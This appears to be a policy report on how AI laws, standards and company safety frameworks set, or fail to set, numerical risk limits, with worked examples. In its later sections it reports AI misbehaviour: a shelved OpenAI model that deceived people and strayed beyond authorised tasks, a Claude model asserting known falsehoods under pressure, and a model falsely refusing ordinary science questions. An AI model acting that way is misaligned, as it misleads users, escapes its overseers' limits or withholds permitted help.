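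In October 2026 *Politico* obtained a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if its risks exceeded nearly the same figures. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model would have to pose a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and that no other federal agency could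 suspend the model.

TechSpot joked that causing $999 million of damage and killing 49 people was apparently not a problem. Any threshold has this awkward edge, and the more serious objections concern the procedure around it. In Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, critics make four main complaints:

- Evaluators could certify themselves and would meet no set standards, so they would probably compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit.
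- The court would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use.
- The bill would override state laws such as SB 53, and would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any tightening would need a new act of Congress.

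Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the figures came directly from Californian law and conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He defended the court's role, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses that power. Mowshowitz thinks that the government should be able to block a model first and argue afterwards, because some frontier risks can't be undone. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the company would revise the draft.

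Lowering the figure from 50 people to 10 would probably change less than lowering the burden of proof. A judge would still need evidence that the deaths were foreseeable and imminent, and no test of a model produces a count of deaths.

### Why a body count is not yet a test

The figures in both texts describe how severe an incident must be, but risk also depends on likelihood, and neither text gives a probability. Suppose evaluators find that a new model would raise the success rate of a certain cyberattack from 2 to 6 per cent. If criminals attempt 50 such attacks a year, the model adds

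50 × (0.06 − 0.02) = 2 successful attacks a year

If 1 successful attack in 1,000 causes more than $1 billion of damage, the model adds about a 1 in 500 chance of such an incident each year. One judge might consider that a foreseeable, imminent risk and another might not, and both readings would fit the words. If the share is actually 1 in 50, the added chance is about 1 in 25.

Evaluators can measure only some of the quantities in this calculation. They can test the model on simulated networks and count how often it succeeds. They can't measure the number of criminals, the quality of victims' defences or the damage from a successful attack in a laboratory, and many of these will change after release. Investigators can estimate the damage fairly well after an attack, but that is too late to help decide whether to release the model.

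The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a similar problem with OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules. The blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A law can still require companies to prepare for such risks, as SB 53 does, but a company cannot pass or fail an evaluation or audit until the methods for it exist.

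Most of the harms that concern social scientists would fall outside California's definition. If a health chatbot contributed to 60 deaths a year by missing strokes and meningitis in 60 separate conversations, those deaths would not qualify, because no single incident would involve more than 50 people. A hiring model that unfairly rejected a million applicants would not qualify either.

To turn the 50 deaths into a test a developer can run before release, someone has to decide what probability is tolerable and then work back to a result that evaluators can observe. For the cyberattack, that might be a limit on how many of 20 simulated company networks the model can break into unaided. This limit would be a capability threshold, only as reliable as the estimates that connect it to real attacks.

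## Rules that require limits but leave the number open

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to set limits on risk before they test a product, but does not specify the values of those limits. The rules for high-risk AI systems cover finished products with sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants. The rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk cover the most capable foundation models, whatever people use them for. If a recruitment company builds a product on such a model, the company must follow the high-risk rules and the model's developer must follow the rules for models.

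### Acceptable risk in high-risk systems

Article 9 of the AI Act applies to the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is "judged to be acceptable". Before release, it must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose.

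These duties provide most of a quantified guardrail. The provider must set a metric and a threshold in advance. The Act supplies the consequence: a system that fails its requirements cannot lawfully go on sale, and providers that sell one anyway risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the Act doesn't specify the acceptable level of risk or the test threshold, or connect the two. A provider could decide that ten serious harms a year are acceptable, set a pass mark of 1 failure in 100, and never calculate whether that pass mark keeps harms within the limit.

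The legal researcher Jonas Schuett examined an earlier version of this article in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*. That version, the European Commission's draft, referred to "preliminarily defined" metrics and thresholds. Schuett took a probabilistic threshold to be a special kind of metric, measured on a scale of probability. He thought nobody could give general advice on which metrics or thresholds to use, and that providers would have to experiment, because the right choice depends on the context and the field had no established practice.

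The final wording, "prior defined", makes it clearer that a company can't run the test first and then pick a threshold its system has already met. Schuett's main point still holds because lawmakers added no list of metrics or values, and they did not change Article 9 when they amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

The draft also told providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered unworkable. The Act now requires them to reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible". Read literally, that wording still leaves out cost, which is central to the British ALARP test. The article now covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information, so a provider of hiring software doesn't have to decide how many lost recruitment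 jobs would be acceptable.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It also requires providers to declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 15(2), as published on the AI Act Explorer, requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, but doesn't require it to set a minimum.

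A buyer can therefore find out that a system is 85 per cent accurate without learning whether 85 per cent is good enough. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, attributes much of the difficulty to the Act's breadth, since the same article covers very different techniques and uses. A checklist in *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates evidence that an assessor can tick off from questions that need judgement in context, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use.

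### When a foundation model comes under these rules

A language model comes under Article 9 when somebody builds it into a system with a high-risk purpose, but it is not a high-risk system by itself, even if it can sort CVs. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan as examples of high-risk purposes.

The chatbots in the earlier examples might not all be classified as high-risk if companies sold them in the EU. One that explained benefit rules in general terms probably would not be, but a system that assessed whether a claimant was eligible would be. The health chatbot would probably count as a medical device, because it tells people whether their symptoms need urgent care. It would also be a high-risk AI system if medical device law required an outside body to assess it.

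The Act can treat an employer as the provider of a new high-risk system if it changes a general chatbot's intended purpose to ranking applicants, even if the employer writes no software. The chatbot company must then give the employer documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the company's terms of use can therefore leave the employer to do the testing alone.

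A business that deliberately builds a high-risk product on someone else's model is better placed, because it must have a written agreement with the supplier covering the information, technical access and help it needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council changed the rules so that breaches of these duties can be fined. The agreement could give the business the model's test results, though these would rarely cover its own use of the model.

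### Risk tiers for the most capable models

Article 55 sets duties for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category the Act defines partly by the computing power used in training. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The article contains no threshold and, unlike Article 9, does not require the remaining risk to be acceptable.

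The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills much of that gap. Independent experts wrote it with the Commission's support, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies may sign it to show how they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on acceptable risk. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other adequate way.

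Under that chapter, a developer goes through the following steps for each systemic risk it has identified:

1. It defines measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do. It may also use the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other metrics. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound.
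3. It compares the model with the tiers and leaves a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may not work as expected.
4. It goes ahead with development or release only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess the risk again.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. It is the closest of the four to the harms that social scientists study.

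The Code requires a tier and a safety margin, but the developer chooses where the tier starts and how large the margin is. Suppose a developer measures manipulation by having volunteers discuss a political question with either its model or a trained campaigner, then comparing how much each group's opinions change. It sets its top tier to start when the model moves opinion by 10 percentage points more than the campaigner, and the model's result is 7 points. With a margin of 2 points, the developer treats the result as 9 and may release the model. With a margin of 4, it treats the result as 11 and may not.

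A tier of this kind is a capability threshold, which limits what the model could do in an experiment. After release, the model may mislead far more or far fewer voters than the experiment suggests. The Code accepts estimates of risk in words as well as in figures, so a developer can satisfy it without estimating how many voters the model would mislead.

Most of the other parts of a guardrail are present. Signatories must review their safety frameworks at least once a year and must name the people responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides that responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and describes this as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification.

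### How far the Code covers rights and society

Besides the four systemic risks, signatories also have to look for others that could affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and democratic processes, as well as hateful or false content.

A developer has more discretion to leave these out. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Bias meets the second and third conditions fairly easily, but the first is harder to meet because much weaker models are biased too. GPT-3.5 suggested lower-paid jobs to people from poorer countries, and a developer could argue that a fault of such an old model is not specific to advanced ones.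 A regulator could reply that the same bias does more harm in a more capable model, because employers trust it with more decisions.

The drafters moved closer to the developers' position. Their first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final Code mentions discrimination only among the further risks that companies should consider.

If a developer identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it may use acceptance criteria other than capability tiers where tiers are unsuitable, as it may for any risk outside the four. For instance, it could refuse to release a model that changes its career advice in more than 1 of 100 conversations when only the user's nationality changes. The Code therefore allows signatories to set a limit on a social harm but doesn't require them to.

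Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could challenge a developer for setting a weak tier or leaving out a risk. But without a published value to compare the tier with, the Office would have to show that the developer's own reasoning was inadequate.

### A ban that depends on an unstated rate

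Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned certain AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban includes "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. The ban is absolute for products built for this purpose.

A more flexible test applies to general image generators. Selling one is illegal if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them reliably. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. It lists run-time filters and refusal training among the possible measures. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or learn about.

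Suppose users of an image generator make a million attempts a month to undress a real person. If 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the system produces 1,000 such images a month, compared with 10 if 1 in 100,000 succeeds. The law doesn't set a rate at which the safeguards become sufficient, so the provider has to choose one and defend it if a regulator asks. A business that deliberately uses the system to make even one such image breaks the ban, even if the system's provider complies with it. The ban doesn't cover people who make such images privately, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, but other laws, including criminal law, may apply to them.

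### Later dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council signed the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for systems defined by their use, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

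One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that anyone can follow to be presumed compliant. The Commission requested them in 2023 from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one had appeared and the rest were still in development.

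The published standard is EN 18286. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises and documents its work. A provider could follow it closely and still not know what error rate to allow.

Under the scope clause of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard circulated for comment in May 2026, providers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft has separate procedures for the criteria on each residual risk and on the overall risk, and makes management responsible for a policy on setting them. The provider itself then evaluates whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

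The draft covers health, safety and fundamental rights, and sets no acceptable level of risk for any of them. Part of its annex on fundamental rights covers how to establish acceptability criteria for "interferences" with those rights. The annex is informative, which in a European standard means it gives guidance but adds no requirements, so a provider could follow the standard while using a different method for rights.

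The drafters took the approach from medical technology. ISO's risk management standard, *Medical devices* (2019), contains almost the same sentence about criteria and levels. The approach works better there because manufacturers can use clinical trials and injury records to choose a number. Companies have far less evidence about how often hiring software wrongly rejects people.

It may not even be clear what to count. *EC consultation on High Risk AI* (2025), submitted to the Commission by the Vrije Universiteit Brussel research group d.pia.lab, argued that the notion of a risk to fundamental rights remains unclear, and asked for examples and a more detailed method of assessing how seriously a system interferes with a right. It also asked whether rights from ordinary EU legislation count, such as a consumer's right to withdraw from a purchase. The answer would change which failures a provider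 has to include in its metric.

The draft may still change, since a formal vote follows the public consultations, and Germany's ended only on 11 November 2026. Outsiders have had limited means to influence it. DIN, the German standards body, sold the draft from €173.40, according to its catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management* (2026). On 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

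No standard is being prepared for general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested one and pointed developers to the Code instead. Signing the Code does not give developers a presumption of compliance, because only a harmonised standard can do that. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal legal act, so the Code remains voluntary.

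The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the EU postponed them without fixing this. Someone who wanted stricter limits could also object to the delay. Providers now have an extra 12 or 16 months, but if the final risk standard keeps its scope clause, they will still have to work out the numerical limits themselves.

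### Voluntary guidance in the United States and Singapore

The American *AI Risk Management Framework* gives organisations even more freedom. It "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the acceptable level of risk depends on the use and on the organisation's legal duties and goals. NIST asks organisations to follow any existing rules in their sector and otherwise to define a reasonable tolerance of their own. They should document it, check that the residual risk stays within it, and decide on that basis whether to proceed.

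NIST sets a qualitative outer limit, under which development and deployment should stop if severe harm is occurring or imminent, or a catastrophic risk is present, until the organisation can manage the risk. Its profile for generative AI comes close to a quantified guardrail by suggesting minimum performance thresholds for a "go/no-go" decision on release, but it suggests no values for them. NIST does not penalise companies that ignore the framework.

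Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have adapted NIST's framework into a more demanding version for developers of foundation models, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models*. It keeps the framework's structure but makes thresholds for unacceptable risk one of its highest priorities. Under the profile, developers should set these thresholds early and refuse to proceed if a model crosses them. This shifts the focus from how much risk a company is willing to take to what it must never do, though developers still have to define most of the thresholds in measurable terms.

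A related Berkeley paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for AI* (2025), recommends thresholds for discrimination, toxic content, manipulation and socioeconomic disruption as well as for weapons and cyberattacks. It covers more social harms than the four risks that signatories of the EU Code must assess. The Code's narrower list was a choice, since other experts considered thresholds for discrimination worth having.

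In 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a draft *Starter Kit for Safety Testing of LLM-Based Applications*, which covers false statements, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data and vulnerability to malicious prompts. The kit is for testing the finished application, including the deployer's own instructions, documents and filters. It is voluntary and has no universal pass mark. Companies can use AI Verify, the country's older testing framework, to check their claims about a system, but it doesn't define ethical standards either.

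Singapore also ran a pilot in 2025 that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms. Two of its lessons were that the context determines which risks are worth testing and that companies should not expect to find suitable test data ready-made. This makes it harder to choose a threshold, because a company can't adopt another's limit if the two have tested different things.

### A hiring assistant and its missing numbers

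Suppose a Dutch company sells a hiring assistant to employers across the EU. The assistant, which runs on another developer's language model, summarizes and scores each CV, and recruiters interview the highest-scoring candidates. The company would need at least the following documents.

| Document | Source in the AI Act | What the company must choose for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management records | Article 9 | How much risk of unfair rejection is acceptable, for each hazard and overall |
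| Technical documentation, with signed test reports | Articles 9 and 11 | Metrics, pass marks, sample sizes and level of confidence |
| Records on the quality of data | Article 10 | How large a bias in the data needs correction |
| Instructions for use | Articles 13 and 15 | The meaning of "accuracy" and the level to declare |
| Written agreement with the model's supplier | Article 25 | How large a change in the model the supplier must report |
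| Description of the quality management system | Article 17 | How often to repeat the tests |
| Monitoring plan for after release | Article 72 | The rate of errors or complaints that leads to a correction |
| Declaration of conformity | Article 47 | Nothing further |

For hiring systems, the company can carry out the conformity assessment itself. No outside body has to approve its numbers before the product goes on sale, although authorities can demand the documents later.

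The company first tests for discrimination against women. It writes 2,000 CVs and makes two copies of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The assistant selects both copies in 390 pairs, only the man's copy in 30, only the woman's in 10 and neither in the remaining 1,570. In total, it selects 420 CVs with men's names and 400 with women's. The company could summarise this result in two ways.

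| Metric | Result | A limit it would pass | A limit it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the name changes the outcome | 40 ÷ 2,000 = 2% | At most 5% | At most 1% |
| Women's selection rate ÷ men's | 20% ÷ 21% = 0.95 | At least 0.8 | At least 0.98 |

Article 9 doesn't rule out any of these four limits in advance. The 0.8 comes from American guidelines, and EU equality law has no equivalent figure. Under EU law, discrimination depends on whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer can justify it. A court could therefore find discrimination in a product that had comfortably passed the company's own test.

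The company also has to decide how certain it wants to be that the true rate is within its limit. If the limit is 2.5 per cent of pairs, the observed rate of 2 per cent passes, but the product fails if the company requires 95 per cent confidence, because the upper bound on the true rate is then about 2.6 per cent. The Act doesn't define "probabilistic thresholds", which could mean limits on a rate or required levels of confidence.

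The company could choose a limit by working out how many applicants each one would affect. If employers use the assistant for 500,000 applications a year and the test CVs resemble the real ones, a 2 per cent rate means about 10,000 people a year would get a different result under a different name. A 1 per cent limit would allow 5,000, and a 0.1 per cent limit would allow 500. The 0.1 per cent limit would be the easiest to defend, but to show with 95 per cent confidence that the assistant meets it, the company would need to test at least 2,995 pairs and find no changes.

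The company must then do the same work for ethnicity, age and disability, which CVs reveal less directly. Invented CVs may miss some of these effects, and real applicants' data on ethnicity or health is legally sensitive. The Act lets providers use such data to detect bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The company must record why it needed the data, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first.

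Accuracy is harder still, because hiring has no agreed list of right answers. The company might declare 99 per cent if it measures how often the assistant extracts facts from CVs correctly, but 85 per cent if it measures agreement with experienced recruiters, and part of that agreement could reflect shared prejudice. It could also compare successful applicants' scores with their later performance, but it would learn nothing about the people employers turned away. All three are accuracy metrics, so a buyer who saw only the 99 per cent could easily misunderstand what the product does well.

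Finally, the company has to use these results to judge the overall residual risk. Suppose the assistant meets its limits for sex and ethnicity but scores people with career gaps slightly too low. The company may decide that a warning to recruiters is enough, or that the product isn't ready. The Act contains no formula for weighing one group's result against another's.

If the company starts selling the assistant before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once its design changes significantly. If the assistant is intended for public authorities, however, the company must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change, while a minor update might not. The Act sets no threshold for how large the change must be, so the company would initially have to judge this itself.

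## Limits that AI companies set for themselves

Developers of the most capable models began setting their own limits before European law required any. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and twelve eventually did. The EU Code of Practice now requires its signatories to produce a similar document.

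### From a named danger to a safeguard

In a typical framework, a company first names a danger, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. It then describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that danger much worse. Finally, it lists the safeguards it must have in place before people use a model that has reached the threshold.

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety-test report OpenAI published with the model, Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI encrypted its stored copies of the model, monitored the model's actions and reasoning during internal use, and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. It then released Astra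 on 3 September 2026, with extra monitoring for customers who let the model use tools.

Crossing the threshold therefore led to more safeguards and then to a release. OpenAI does promise in its framework to "halt further development" at the Critical level, but only until it judges that adequate safeguards exist.

A capability threshold therefore does not limit harm. Astra would have crossed the threshold even if no criminal had ever gained access. The health chatbot from the earlier examples could miss a thousand strokes a year without crossing any threshold, because no framework treats bad medical advice as a dangerous ability.

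*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) found that most frameworks cover only two to four dangers. These are usually weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and less often harmful manipulation. Discrimination, hateful content, everyday misinformation and emotional dependence are missing. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Neither company explains how the excluded risks fail these criteria. Discrimination probably fails because it existed long before language models, and dependence on a chatbot because it develops over months. The criteria are reasonable for a document about catastrophes, but they exclude most of the risks that social scientists worry about, however many people those risks affect.

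### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent, for a subject the company did not mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

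| Group of criteria | Median score | Best company | Score for combining every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Overall, Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 per cent and Cohere, in last place, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of their shortfall by adopting commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

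The scores were especially low on risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state the most risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, such as less than a 1 per cent chance a year of more than $500 million in damage. No company did. xAI came fairly close on severity, with a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But neither company said how likely such an event could be before it would hold back a model. California's figure of 50 deaths also lacks a probability.

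Nor did any company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse. The researchers give the example of a rule requiring that attempts to trick the model succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. That rule would be a quantified guardrail if it also had a test procedure and a consequence for breaking it.

The scores depend on the researchers' idea of a good framework. Several of them had helped write the benchmark behind the criteria, and SaferAI had advised G42, the Emirati company that came third. They also scored only what companies had written. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind, but another assessment that used a wider range of evidence gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. A company can also break a promise that earned it points, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the model card it had committed to. The finding about risk tolerance is more reliable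 than the ranking, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

### Revisions that removed numbers and consequences

Two companies made their frameworks less specific during the study. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that substantially accelerated AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024. The new version kept the acceleration threshold but dropped the figure. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several statements about its own actions. Its final version also left out the earlier draft's specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity.

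The third version of Anthropic's framework, released in February 2026, removed the company's promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what competitors did. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's lengthy explanation of its reasons with the unexplained changes at the other two companies. Still, the revision removed a stated consequence, which was one of the parts the frameworks had come closest to supplying.

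OpenAI continued to sort models by capability. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November 2026 OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first released model at the "High" level for AI self-improvement, meaning that the model could help build better AI. OpenAI released it with the safeguards that this rating required.

### Rates in system cards

Companies do measure social harms, but they report the results in system cards and usually keep them separate from the frameworks. OpenAI took difficult conversations from real use and measured the share of GPT-6 Astra's replies that complied with company policies. It also assessed false refusals, responses to hidden signs of self-harm or violence, and six risks to users under 18, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. Anthropic's tests cover suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias, social bias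 and election integrity.

The companies mostly compare these results with those of earlier models.

| Harm | Reported result | Pass mark | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol | A "safety bar" with no figure | None given with the results |
| False refusals, OpenAI | Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors | None given | None given |
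| False refusals, Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest rates of any recent model | None given | None given |
| Election integrity, Anthropic | Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline replies than Opus 4.8 | None given | None given |
| Child safety, Google | Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, met "required launch thresholds" | Exists, but Google did not publish it | The word "required" implies no launch |

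Google's child safety test comes closest to a guardrail. It has a limit and an implied consequence, but outsiders cannot judge whether the limit is strict.

A comparison with the previous model may miss a real decline. OpenAI found that Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on hateful content in images and described the difference as not statistically significant. Suppose a company tests its old and new models on 500 prompts each, and unsafe replies rise from 10 to 18. That 80 per cent increase is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A rule that blocked only significant declines would allow this one, and could allow another in the next model.

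Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's recent models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but without a limit, readers can't tell whether the result was close to one that would have led to withholding the model, or whether no plausible result on that test would have done so.

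Companies have good reasons to hesitate before setting a permanent pass mark for these tests. OpenAI builds its harmful-reply test around cases that its existing models handle badly, and replaces tests when models start to get nearly everything right. A score of 90 per cent this year may therefore represent better behaviour than 98 per cent on last year's test. Tests also contain mistakes. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected its scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. But a company could still publish a pass mark for each version of a test before running it, and state what it would do if it later found an error.

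Two reasonable measures of political bias can give very different results. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives and used another model to judge whether both sides were treated equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 per cent and GPT-5 in 89 per cent, though all these models are now out of date. A month earlier, OpenAI had estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed any sign of political bias. Both results could be right, because most people don't ask a chatbot to argue for one side of a political dispute. But if the limit were 1 per cent, GPT-5 would exceed it on the first measure, while ChatGPT would be well within it on the second.

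The rate of false refusals likewise depends on whether testers examine the model or the finished product. Anthropic runs Claude Fable 5 with run-time filters that pass some requests to an older model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks in one long-task test, and some of the requests it flagged as "cybersecurity or biology" were science questions. Customers use the finished product, so a limit on false refusals should apply to that.

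### Suicidal planning, psychosis and emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI published unusually detailed figures about ChatGPT users in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to change how ChatGPT responds to these users. An accompanying post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, estimates how common such conversations were and how often two versions of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in difficult test conversations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

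| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Desired replies, August version | Desired replies, October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

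The shares of weekly users, and the numbers of people calculated from them, are rough. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change a great deal because these conversations are rare and hard to detect. If its detector wrongly flagged 1 user in 1,000 (0.1 per cent) for signs of psychosis, those errors alone would exceed the 0.07 per cent in the table.

OpenAI chose hard conversations for the test, so it would also be a mistake to multiply the 9 per cent of undesired replies about suicide by 1.2 million people. For real use, it gave a relative figure, a 65 to 80 per cent reduction in replies that fell short. A 65 per cent reduction would leave 3.5 bad replies in 100 if there had been 10 before, and 0.35 if there had been 1. The clinicians who judged the replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so whether a model reaches a pass mark of 90 per cent could depend on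 who judges it.

OpenAI decided to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases, and it appears to have done so. Astra's card includes emotional reliance among the tests for teenagers, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections on a mental health benchmark and on simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. But OpenAI did not say what score would stop a release. A limit of 80 per cent would have blocked the August version on all three tests, if the company had had them then. OpenAI properly measured two of these harms only after GPT-5 was already in use, which is an argument for adding tests early, even before anyone can defend a threshold.

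### A release that OpenAI stopped

A company can enforce a limit that it has not published. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

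The public therefore knows which kinds of behaviour caused concern, but not how often they occurred, what rate would have been acceptable or whether OpenAI had set that rate in advance. The company had already said that it used "blocking" alignment tests before allowing staff to use Astra models widely. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it added that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

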